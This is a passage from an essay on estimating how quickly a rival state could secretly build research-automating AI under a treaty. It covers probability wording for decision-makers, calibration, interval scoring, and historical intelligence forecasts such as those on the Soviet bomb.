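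The analysts should therefore estimate the short tail separately instead of reading it off the curve. They can list the ways the rival could finish in three months and give each a probability. If the total is well above 2.4 percent, they should add the fast cases to the mixture. If they can't think of any way it could happen, the 2.4 percent may be too high, although failing to think of a shortcut is weak evidence that none exists.

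## Putting the estimate into words and numbers for decision-makers

In March 1951, a National Intelligence Estimate, the joint judgement of the American intelligence agencies, concluded that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, who had helped write it, what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 percent. This jolted the chairman, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the same question of his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates, who had all agreed to the wording. Their answers ranged from about 20 percent to 80 percent.

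Kent admits in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he was more disturbed by the second discovery, that the board had approved a sentence without noticing that its members disagreed about what it meant.

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) describes a more damaging case from 1961. The Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the planned Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30 percent chance of success, but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance". The report's author expected readers to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable.

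A breakout estimate can fail in the same way if analysts spend months building a distribution and then tell a minister that the rival "could break out within months".

### Kent's table

Kent's remedy was to fix the odds that each phrase stood for. He and a colleague, the lawyer Max Foster, began with eleven phrases and assigned odds to each. They soon gave up on this version, because the evidence rarely justified such fine distinctions and no reader could have recovered them from the words. Their second version had five levels:

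| Phrase | Chance |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

They reserved "possible" and "possibility" for important matters on which nobody could give odds, and they banned adjectives before either word, as in "serious possibility".

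Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", objected that he was giving language a bogus precision. They also pointed out that many readers would miss the intended meaning however carefully he defined his terms. Kent accepted the second point but deplored it. Some supporters wanted the table printed in the back of every estimate, but it never was. A survey described in David Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* gives both sides some support. Respondents generally agreed on what "probable" meant but disagreed a lot about many other expressions.

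### The scales now in use

Kent's idea eventually became official policy. American analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards*, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued in 2015 and has since amended. British analysts use the Probability Yardstick of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA). PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) contains the current version.

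| American term | Range | British term | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | 55–75% |
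| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

Neighbouring American bands share an endpoint, so a chance of exactly 20 percent could be either "very unlikely" or "unlikely". The British bands have gaps between them, which keeps neighbouring terms distinct, but an analyst who puts the chance at 38 percent has no term for it. The two scales also differ in the middle, where a 42 percent chance is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one. Allies who share a breakout estimate should therefore give the number as well as the term.

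PHIA uses words because most intelligence judgements don't rest on quantitative data, and readers might think a figure such as 55 percent is more precise than it is. The American directive requires analysts to use its terms but doesn't forbid adding a number. Some agencies are stricter. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, quote a 2015 memorandum in which the Defense Intelligence Agency said it "does not condone the use of probability percentages in its products". The agency had experimented with percentages in 1976.

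### Likelihood and confidence

*Likelihood* is the chance that something is true or will happen, and *confidence* describes how good the basis for that judgement is. Most people would say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads. Someone who knows nothing about a two-candidate election abroad might also say 50 percent, but with low confidence.

The American and British governments both tell analysts to report confidence separately from likelihood. The American directive bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low after considering the quality of the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They then state what remains uncertain and, where appropriate, how further work could reduce that uncertainty.

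Analysts often fail to separate probability from confidence. The American intelligence agencies' 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election included a scale of probability terms, but Friedman and colleagues point out that its key judgements used none of them. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that President Putin had wanted to help Donald Trump win, and the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence", but readers had to guess how likely each agency thought this was.

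President Obama met the same confusion in spring 2011, when he asked his advisers how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The leader of the CIA team said 95 percent, the agency's deputy director said 60, most people were at about 80, and some were as low as 30 or 40. Obama complained that the spread of estimates gave him "not more certainty but more confusion" and settled on 50/50.

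Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, argue that the analysts should have given Obama one number. Suppose one urn has 40 percent red marbles and another has 80 percent. Someone who draws from one of them without knowing which is which has a 60 percent chance of drawing red. In the same way, an adviser who finds 40 and 80 percent equally plausible should say 60, and one who finds the higher figure twice as credible should say 67. Weighting the estimates of 40, 60, 80 and 95 percent equally would have given Obama 69 percent. One of the low estimates came from a team told to be sceptical, which was a reason to give it less weight.

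The same logic applies to the mixed models in the previous section. The 38 percent chance of breakout within eight months was an equally weighted average of 76 percent from the fast model and less than 1 percent from the slow one.

Averaging analysts' estimates assumes that they have seen the same evidence. Suppose two analysts both start from a 5 percent chance that a country will attack its neighbour. One learns that the country is secretly importing arms and moves to 30 percent. The other learns of unannounced air force exercises and moves to 40 percent. If they shared what they knew, both would probably go above 40, so the average of 35 is too low. This error is especially likely in breakout estimates because the analysts who track chip shipments and those who track the recruitment of researchers often work in different offices. They need to exchange evidence before anyone combines their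 numbers.

Many people prefer known odds to unknown ones and lower their estimate of success when they have little evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that caution belongs in the decision, where officials weigh how bad each outcome would be. If analysts shorten their estimate of a rival's breakout time to be safe, and planners who don't know this add their own safety margin, the treaty includes the same caution twice.

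Friedman and Zeckhauser also object that labels such as "low confidence" don't help an official decide whether to act now or wait. They propose that analysts report how far the estimate might move within a stated period as new information arrives, which they call its *responsiveness*. In one of their hypothetical cases, analysts have exhausted every source and put the chance that bin Laden is in the compound at 70 percent. After another month of study, they are equally likely to say 60, 70 or 80 percent, so Obama gains little by waiting. In another case, the estimate is also 70 percent, but within a month there is a 35 percent chance of proof that bin Laden is there, a 15 percent chance of proof that he isn't, and a 50 percent chance of learning nothing. Obama then has a strong case for waiting, unless bin Laden is likely to notice the surveillance and flee.

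In both cases the possible future estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average 70 percent, because analysts who expect their estimate to rise should raise it today. Readers can use this to check whether a statement about future evidence is consistent with the current estimate.

Few officials get this kind of information. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (2017), Friedman and Zeckhauser note that analysts and decision-makers often struggle to define "confidence".

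### Do numbers convey false precision?

The usual argument against numbers is that they suggest more knowledge than analysts have. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading intelligence textbook, asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction". The National Intelligence Council, which produces American intelligence estimates, said in 2007 that precise numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend".

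If Lowenthal is right, rounding a forecast to the nearest verbal band should not reduce its accuracy. It might even improve it, since forecasters tend to be overconfident and rounding can moderate their most extreme judgements. Friedman and colleagues tested this on 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a team in forecasting tournaments that an American intelligence research agency began sponsoring in 2011. Participants gave percentages for questions such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The researchers rounded these forecasts to match the ways officials commonly express uncertainty, then compared the accuracy of the rounded and original versions. They treated phrases such as "we judge" as dividing the scale into two bands, confidence levels as dividing it into three, and the official probability terms as dividing it into seven.

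Coarser forecasts were consistently less accurate. The result held across scoring rules and question types, and didn't depend on extreme probabilities or short time horizons. A broad range of forecasters, not just the most skilled, could make finer distinctions than the verbal scales allow.

The study shows that ordinary judgements about world politics contain more information than seven bands can convey. It can't show the same for AI breakouts, because the researchers could only score questions whose answers had become known. An analyst who has never seen a breakout may well be unable to tell a 16 percent chance from an 18 percent one. But the bands are far wider than that, and most planners would care whether the chance of failure was 5 percent or 20 percent.

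Even a good estimate can also mislead when it is given as a number, because officials might mistake a percentage for a scientific measurement and act too boldly. In experiments, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser gave national security professionals and paid online participants short accounts of a proposed hostage rescue, drone strike, or aid to local forces fighting an insurgency. Half the participants, chosen at random, read probabilities in words and the rest read percentages. For example, one group read that it was "likely" the hostages were at the suspected location, and the other read that the chance was 65 percent. Everyone then rated, on a seven-point scale, their support for acting and their support for waiting for more information.

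Percentages made people more cautious, if they made any difference. Among 1,458 online participants, average support for action was 0.45 points lower with percentages than with words. Among 208 officials, mostly military officers, the drop was 0.10 points, which could easily be chance. A further 199 officials read only a version of the hostage case with middling odds. Their average support for the rescue was lower with percentages than with words (4.52 versus 5.33), and their support for waiting was higher (4.11 versus 3.14). The evidence that percentages make officials more cautious comes mainly from one scenario, but no group showed signs that percentages generally make people bolder.

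A second experiment tested how using numbers affects the people who produce the estimates. The researchers asked officials and paid online participants 35 questions about foreign affairs, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Participants who answered in percentages were more overconfident than those who answered in words, especially if they were poor at judging probabilities. A plausible reason is that people who feel nearly sure start from 100 percent and come down only to 90 or 95, whereas the phrase "very likely" allows for chances as low as 80. The researchers suggest that training could correct this, so an office that starts using numbers should plan for that training.

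The objection is still partly right about breakout estimates, because printing the running example's chance of breakout within three months as "2.4 percent" would claim too much precision. Suppose the analysts keep the median at 12 months but can't choose between a log standard deviation of 0.5 and one of 0.9. The narrower spread gives a 0.3 percent chance within three months and 8 percent within six, while the wider one gives 6.2 percent and 22 percent. Both give 50 percent within 12 months. If the two spreads are equally plausible, the analysts should report the averages, which are about 3 percent for three months and 15 percent for six. They can solve most of the problem by rounding to whole percentages and warning readers that the figure for the shortest period is the least reliable. Replacing the figure with "remote" doesn't help, because readers still have to choose a number in order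 to act, and they know less about the subject than the analysts do.

Kent would have allowed an exception here, because he thought no one could estimate the odds on some questions and wanted analysts to write only "possible" in those cases. Friedman and Zeckhauser hold that analysts can always express a degree of belief as a number, however poor the evidence, by using imaginary bets like those used to question experts. Their view is more useful to a treaty planner, who has to set some detection time. If the analysts say only that a fast breakout is possible, the planner's choice will still imply a probability, but no one will have examined it.

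### Why the scales fit a duration badly

The official scales were made for events that either happen or don't, such as an invasion. Breakout time is a quantity, so an analyst must choose a deadline before calling a breakout likely or unlikely. On the American scale, a successful breakout in the running example has "almost no chance" within three months, is "very unlikely" within six, has a "roughly even chance" within 12 and is "very likely" within 24. All four phrases describe the same estimate, and an official could make the rival sound harmless or alarming by choosing which one to quote.

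The British scale has the added problem of lacking a term for a 50 percent chance, which falls in the gap between "realistic possibility" and "likely". Analysts therefore can't use its terms to express the most natural single fact about the distribution, because the chance that breakout takes no longer than the median is 50 percent by definition.

Even with a deadline, one phrase can cover a wide range of estimates. On the American scale, "very unlikely within six months" means a chance of 5 to 20 percent. With the running example's spread, the median breakout time could then be anywhere from 11 to 19 months. A treaty that leaves six months for detection and response would fail against one attempt in five if the median is 11 months, and one in 20 if it is 19.

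A verbal estimate can also omit how far breakout time might extend beyond the stated limit. In 2025, the Defense Intelligence Agency judged that Iran would need "probably less than one week" to enrich enough uranium for a bomb. On the scale in Directive 203, "probably" means a 55 to 80 percent chance, which leaves a 20 to 45 percent chance of a week or more. Readers can't tell from the judgement whether "more" means nine days or three months. For AI, the omission would be much larger because the long tail may run to years.

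An estimate of breakout time should give several deadlines, each with a single probability that breakout will take less time than that. Friedman and Zeckhauser distinguish probabilities from outcomes. The number of weapons a state owns is an outcome, and reducing the possible values to one hides differences that matter. Breakout time is also an outcome, so it needs a whole distribution. The chance that it is shorter than six months is a probability, and the decision-maker needs only one figure for that.

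### The running example in three forms

The analysts in the running example, whose distribution has a median of 12 months, could report it to their government in a single worst-case sentence:

> The rival could build an AI that automates AI research within four months of breaking the agreement.

The sentence "The rival could break out in four months" is true, and an official in a hurry will remember it. About six attempts in a hundred would be that fast. But the sentence would be equally true if the figure were six in ten thousand, because "could" rules out only impossibility. An official can use it to check whether detection and response together take less than four months. If they take six months, the official can't tell from the sentence whether the shortfall is serious or how much it would be worth spending to remove it.

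Analysts who follow the American directive might write this instead:

> If the rival made a secret attempt, it is very unlikely that it would succeed within six months of its first violation.

The official now has a deadline, a condition and a rough chance, which may be enough to rank this danger against others described on the same scale. But a government willing to accept a 10 percent miss probability can't tell whether a six-month detection and response time is good enough, because "very unlikely" includes chances on both sides of 10 percent. The tone may also mislead. Kent noticed that if something important has a 30 percent chance of being true, calling it "improbable" makes it sound less worrying than the writer intends. Calling a 16 percent chance of losing control of AI development "very unlikely" could have the same effect.

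A fuller statement takes about half a page:

> If the rival secretly tries to build an AI that automates AI research, its estimated chance of success is 2 percent within 3 months of the first violation, 16 percent within 6 months, 50 percent within 12 months and 84 percent within 24 months. A separate estimate covers the chance that it will try. There is an 80 percent chance that success would take between 5 and 29 months. The three-month figure is the least reliable because it depends most on assumptions about unusually fast attempts. All four figures assume that the rival uses only the chips it can hide and has not stolen the other side's best system. A 5 percent chance of such a theft would raise them to 6, 20, 52 and 85 percent. Confidence in the estimate is low because no state has attempted an AI breakout and the evidence on hidden chips is indirect. An audit of chip sales will finish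 within three months, and there is a one-in-five chance that it will find enough missing chips to raise the six-month figure to 40 percent. Otherwise, that figure will fall to 10 percent. Proof that the rival could not add chips during an attempt would mainly lower the 12-month and 24-month figures.

All the numbers, including those for the audit, are invented. They pass the consistency test because a one-in-five chance of 40 percent and a four-in-five chance of 10 percent average to 16 percent.

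Under the existing American directive, analysts should state the assumptions a judgement depends on, explain what happens if those assumptions are wrong, and name evidence that would change the judgement. An agency that has to use the official terms can put them beside the numbers, as in "very unlikely (16 percent)". Friedman and colleagues recommend supplementing words with numbers anyway, and the combination may also reach some of the readers Kent called poets.

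The assumptions need to stay attached to the table. Kent writes that his office once had to estimate how a foreign government might divide nuclear material it didn't yet have among weapons that didn't yet exist. The office printed a warning in red across the tables in case someone separated them from the cautionary text. A breakout table is at least as likely to end up alone on a briefing slide, so at a minimum its title should include the endpoint and the assumption that the rival attempts a breakout.

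With the full statement, an official can compare possible treaties. If detection and response together take 12 months, half of all attempts would succeed before the response took effect. Cutting the total to six months would reduce the miss probability to 16 percent, and cutting it to three would reduce it to about 2 percent. Six months is therefore too slow for the government that would accept 10 percent. But the audit might change that conclusion, so the government may prefer to wait for the result before paying for more inspectors.

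The statement also helps an official who considers theft of the leading system more likely than the analysts do. The official can see that the chance of theft matters most for the shortest deadlines and hardly at all at 24 months. Raising that chance from 5 percent to 20 percent raises the three-month figure to about 16 percent, as high as the original six-month figure.

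## Testing whether the range can be trusted

The analysts in the running example claim an 80 percent chance that a secret breakout would take between 5 and 29 months. A single breakout couldn't prove them wrong, because they gave a one-in-five chance to a result outside that range. Testing their ranges takes many of them, each compared with the actual outcome. If an office has issued a hundred 80 percent ranges, about eighty should have contained the true value. *Calibration* is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. The share of ranges that contain the true value is called *coverage*.

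Calibration alone is easy to fake. An analyst asked for 80% ranges could answer "between a day and a thousand years" eight times out of ten and "under a second" the other two times, and would get the right coverage. Forecasters therefore also aim for *sharpness*, or narrow ranges. As *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) explains, sharpness depends only on the forecast, so anyone can measure it on the day of issue, while calibration also depends on what happens. *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies* (2024) follows the usual rule of making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

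### Scoring a range

The *interval score* combines the two qualities in one number, and lower is better. For a range from $l$ to $u$ that should contain the outcome $y$ with probability $1-\alpha$, it is

$$S = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,\,0).$$

For an 80% interval, $\alpha$ is 0.2 and $2/\alpha$ is 10, so the score is the width of the range in months plus ten points for every month by which the outcome falls outside it.

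Suppose one analyst says 9 to 15 months, another says 5 to 29, and the breakout takes 6 months:

| | 9 to 15 months | 5 to 29 months |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 6 | 24 |
| Penalty for missing | 10 × 3 = 30 | 0 |
| Score | 36 | 24 |

If the breakout had taken 12 months, the narrow range would have scored 6 points and the wide one 24, where lower is better. But if the running example's distribution is right, the narrow range would average about 59 points over many breakouts and the wide one about 39.

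Analysts can also expect their best score when they report the range they actually believe. Lowering the bottom of the range by a month always adds one point to the penalty, but it removes up to ten if the outcome falls below the range. This reduces the expected penalty only while the chance of such an outcome is above one in ten, so the best place for the bottom is the analyst's true 10th percentile. Statisticians call a score with this property *proper*. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) recommends averaging interval scores over several ranges, such as 50% and 80%, to score more of the distribution.

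Most of the narrow range's average penalty comes from breakouts slower than 15 months, which is a drawback for a treaty planner because those are the least dangerous. The planner can instead score the 10th percentile alone, using the *quantile loss*. This adds a penalty of 0.9 points for each month the breakout comes before the stated 10th percentile, or 0.1 for each month it comes after. If the breakout takes 6 months, a 10th percentile of 9 months scores 2.7, and one of 5 months scores 0.1.

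Whatever the score, it takes many outcomes to tell skill from luck. An analyst whose 80 percent intervals contain the truth only 60 percent of the time has a one-in-six chance of getting at least eight out of ten right. With 50 intervals, the chance of getting at least 40 right is well under 1 percent.

### How well analysts have done

One of the most encouraging forecasting records comes from Canada. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) covers 1,514 forecasts by 15 government analysts working on the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. Internal copies of their reports included a probability for each forecast, and two outside experts determined what had happened. The probabilities were on the correct side of 50 percent for 94 percent of the forecasts. The analysts' average Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and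 the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), was 0.074. A perfect forecaster scores zero, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

When the analysts' probabilities didn't match how often events occurred, it was mainly because the analysts were too cautious. The best-fitting correction changed a forecast of 75 percent to 90 percent and one of 25 percent to 10 percent. The analysts were even more cautious on difficult or important questions. A follow-up paper, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), found the same pattern in 2,013 forecasts that expressed probabilities in words.

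*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports the opposite. Its survey collected 63,130 estimates from 1,894 officials at four military education programmes. The officials came from more than forty NATO allies and partners. A typical question was how likely it was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements that the officials considered 90 percent likely were true only 57 percent of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, so they would have done better by answering 50 percent to everything.

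Each end of a range is also a probability statement. An analyst who puts the 10th percentile at 5 months is 90 percent sure that breakout would take longer. If such claims were right only 57 percent of the time, 43 percent of breakouts would be faster than the stated 10th percentile. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people general-knowledge questions and had them give ranges they were 98 percent sure contained the answers. The correct answer fell outside 426 of 1,000 ranges, when it should have fallen outside only about 20.

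The officials answered 30 to 40 questions in one sitting, on many subjects and without help. The Canadians chose what to forecast, wrote about regions they knew, consulted colleagues, and had to defend each forecast to a manager. A careful breakout estimate would go through a process like the Canadians', which is a reason to expect it to be better than the survey results. But Mandel and Barnes didn't score conditional forecasts ("if X happens, then Y is likely"), which made up 15 percent of the judgements in the reports. A breakout estimate is a conditional forecast, because it assumes that the rival tries to break out.

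Forecasting tournaments fall between these two records. Participants in the Good Judgment Project were moderately overconfident, and events they put at 95 percent happened about 85 percent of the time. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* covers two years of such forecasting, in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events. People did better if they had training in probability or worked in teams that shared their reasoning. Individual skill was surprisingly consistent over time, so an office can identify its better forecasters and give their estimates more weight.

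Two minutes of training may help too. Some of the officials in the NATO survey first read a short explanation of how overconfident earlier participants had been. Their average Brier score was 0.274, against 0.291 for those who hadn't read it.

The most closely related forecasting record is on nuclear weapons. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (Miller 2021) examines nearly 200 American assessments from 1957 to 1966 of whether other countries intended to build a bomb. Close to 80 percent of the testable assessments were correct. Accuracy rose from very low in the late 1950s to very high in the 1960s, which Miller attributes to learning from early failures. This is better evidence about estimates of whether a rival will attempt a breakout than about estimates of how long one would take, and the analysts could learn only because they could repeatedly check their assessments against events.

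### How well people have forecast AI

Forecasts of AI progress have been wrong in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median predictions of 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress, with what happened by the end of 2025:

| | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics problems) | 40% | 40.7% |
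| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

More cautious groups have mostly predicted slower progress than occurred. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts what share of a set of difficult programming problems the best AI would solve. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33 percent. The institute concluded that its median expert was probably underestimating progress by a lot. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five, which makes the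 result less dramatic.

However, an earlier tournament run by the same institute in 2022 supports the conclusion. Its domain experts gave AI an 8.6 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, gave it 2.3 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the same participants were too optimistic about green technology, so they weren't simply sceptical of all new technology.

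The AI Futures Project made the opposite mistake in *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario of very rapid progress. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that rate, a step that takes 12 months in the scenario would take about 18.

The scenario had other AI companies 3 to 9 months behind the leader, but the same grading found that the top American companies were 0 to 2 months apart. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) found a similar error in a well-known 2024 essay on the race to advanced AI, whose clearest miss was predicting that openly available models would fade. Both forecasts exaggerated how far followers would fall behind. In Gan's simple formula, catch-up time is proportional to the lag if the share of progress from diffusion stays the same, so a rival 2 months behind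 instead of 6 would need a third of the time. A breakout estimate can therefore be too short because AI progress is slower than expected, or too long because the rival is closer than expected.

### What to test when breakout never happens

If the treaty works, no breakout happens, so analysts have no outcome to check the estimate against. If a violator tries and the other side stops it after eight months, they learn only that breakout would have taken longer than eight months. A successful attempt would give them one actual breakout time, but too late to help. Planners therefore have to test the estimate indirectly, and each indirect test is incomplete.

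The most practical test is to score forecasts of the inputs. Analysts could give 80% intervals for questions like these:

- How many AI chips will the rival declare next year?
- How many months after the leading American model's release will a Chinese developer match its score on a named set of tests?
- If a developer keeps the methods behind a new model secret, how long will another developer take to reproduce it?

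The last question most closely resembles a small breakout. Some such forecasts already exist. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects the world's largest data centres to have a combined capacity of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. *Assessing Estimative Accuracy* points out that analysts can also score judgements about existing facts. In the running example, each analyst could give a range for the number of missing chips before the audit results come out.

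Some inputs are difficult to score even in an open industry. The AI Futures Project still had "extremely wide uncertainty" about how much computation the biggest training runs of 2025 had used. Hidden chips will be even harder to score, and a good record on declared chips doesn't show that analysts can estimate concealed ones. Scoring the inputs also doesn't test the model that combines them, because analysts could be right about every input and wrong about how research speed depends on computing power. Accuracy on short-term questions may not carry over to larger ones either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the 38 questions resolved so far was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risks.

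Exercises with hidden answers can test more of the chain. A government could give a team of engineers a fixed number of chips and have them match a two-year-old model without access to its developer's methods. Analysts who knew only what an intelligence service might learn about the team would estimate when it would finish. In another exercise, they could use satellite images and customs data to estimate a range for the number of chips a cooperating company owned, then compare it with the company's own count.

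Games can provide far more outcomes. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute tests AI forecasters with Freeciv, a version of the strategy game Civilization. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on as often as they like, so they can observe the distribution of outcomes, including what follows a particular action. That would let them score conditional forecasts, which are much harder to check in real life.

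But engineers who rebuild an old model know it can be done, while a rival trying to automate AI research might not know whether that is possible. Nobody in an exercise has a state's resources for deception. And a game has fixed rules, so it can't show whether analysts have misunderstood how AI research works.

The remaining option is to test the method on past cases in which one country or company caught up with another. Analysts would receive only the information available at the start and estimate how long the follower would take. The main problem is hindsight, since people who know how a case ended can't forget it. AI forecasters may help because their developers can restrict them to snapshots of old data and run the same question again, as the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* explains. They are now good enough for this to be worth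 trying. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by a margin too small to distinguish from luck. However, in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier, AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

There are few past cases to test the range against, and the famous American estimates of the Soviet bomb and the "missile gap" erred in opposite directions. Cases in which the follower gave up also tend to leave less of a record, which would make catching up look faster than it usually is. The drivers of nuclear proliferation may also have shifted since 1945, a possibility that *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation* (Kaplow, 2024) examines using a moving window of years. In AI, followers have so far caught up in an industry that publishes and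 sells much of its work, so past cases can't show how fast a secret programme would advance under inspection after the leader has stopped.

### Correcting a range that is too narrow

Suppose the office in the running example has scored 40 of its past forecasts, each given as an 80% interval, and 25 of the intervals contained the outcome. A well-calibrated office would expect about 32, and would have less than a 1 percent chance of getting 25 or fewer if the outcomes were independent.

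The planner can use this record to widen the breakout estimate. On a bell curve, an 80% interval extends 1.28 standard deviations either side of the middle, and an interval that contains 62.5% of outcomes extends 0.89. The office's intervals should have been 1.28/0.89, or about 1.44, times as wide. For a lognormal quantity, that factor applies to the log standard deviation, which rises from 0.7 to about 1.0. If the past intervals were for inputs that multiply together, and the office was equally overconfident about all of them, the same factor applies to their product.

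| | Log standard deviation 0.7 | Log standard deviation 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 4.9 months | 3.3 months |
| Median | 12 months | 12 months |
| 90th percentile | 29 months | 43 months |
| Chance of breakout within 3 months | 2% | 8% |
| Chance of breakout within 6 months | 16% | 24% |
| Chance of breakout within 24 months | 84% | 76% |

The correction does not change the median but more than triples the chance of a breakout within three months. A treaty that allows six months for detection and response would fail against about one attempt in four, instead of one in six.

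Before widening the range, the planner should check whether the 15 misses were mostly on one side. If they were split about evenly between faster and slower outcomes, widening is right. If nearly all the outcomes were faster than the office expected, its median is too high and the whole distribution should shift toward shorter times. Lowering the median to 9 months with the original spread gives a 10th percentile of 3.7 months, close to the 3.3 months from widening. But it also raises the chance of a breakout within a year from 50 to 66 percent, while widening leaves it at 50. Since the public record on AI contains errors in both directions, widening is the better default for an office that can't tell which way its own errors lean.

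The 40 intervals may also contain less evidence than they seem to. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the repeated underestimates of AI progress may be one large correlated error, because AI capabilities tend to advance together. If most of the office's 15 misses had a single cause, such as an unexpected advance in training methods, the case for the full correction is weaker. The planner might then apply only half the correction, using a log standard deviation of 0.85, which puts the 10th percentile at 4.0 months.

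An office without its own track record has to rely on other people's, and most of those suggest that its ranges will be too narrow. The Canadian analysts are an important exception, because correcting for overconfidence would have made their forecasts worse. Mandel and Barnes warn other organisations not to copy the correction they found without first studying their own forecasts. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, argue that intelligence agencies have adopted methods for improving judgement without testing them, and that some of these methods may do harm. The office can test its own correction by applying it to the next batch of input forecasts and comparing the interval scores with and without it.

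Mandel and Barnes also point out that readers may already adjust for a source's known bias. If officials have learned to distrust the office's narrow ranges and the office then widens them, the estimate gets the same correction twice. The analysts should therefore print the original 4.9 months beside the corrected 3.3 and explain the difference.

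## Worst-case figures and the unequal costs of error

Given a range of 5 to 29 months, many officials will ask instead for a single worst-case figure, the soonest the rival could break out. They have some good reasons. One figure is easy to remember, and anyone can check a plan against it. Nobody has to argue about which percentile to use or which deadline to quote, which seems to leave officials less room to make the treaty look better or worse. The two possible errors also look very unequal. Garthoff writes in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that American analysts during the Cold War thought underestimating the Soviet threat could end in defeat, while overestimating it would bring only "over insurance".

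Some worst cases are limits that can be calculated. For example, sixteen H100s would need at least two years to reach the training scale banned by the MIRI draft. But breakout time also depends on hidden chips, stolen ideas and the speed of research, and no calculation can show how much these could shorten it. When they matter, the worst case is only the fastest breakout the analysts could take seriously.

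### An earliest possible date that was too late

On 1 July 1949, a joint committee of American intelligence agencies gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet atomic bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable. The Soviet Union tested one two months later, on 29 August 1949. The committee's worst case had been 12 months away, and its most probable date 48 months away.

*How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) reports that in October 1946, with very little evidence, the analysts gave a range of 1950 to 1953 for the first Soviet bomb. As they studied the question further, they increasingly favoured 1953, so their estimates became more precise but less accurate.

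In June 1947 they also worked out an explicit worst case. Assuming that the Soviets would from then on progress as fast as the Americans had during the war, they arrived at January 1950, which they called the "absolute lower limit". The Soviets tested their first bomb four months before that date.

The Soviets could move faster than the Americans had, because they already knew that a bomb could work. They also had help from captured German scientists and from spies inside the American project, who saved them a year or two, according to Burr (2009), the editor of a collection of declassified documents on the test. The analysts felt safe mainly because pre-war geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had too little uranium. They trusted the surveys despite a report from a source at a chemical plant in Soviet-occupied Germany that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium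 a month, while the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium of that purity was used to extract uranium metal from ore, and this much could have yielded up to 60 tons of metal a month.

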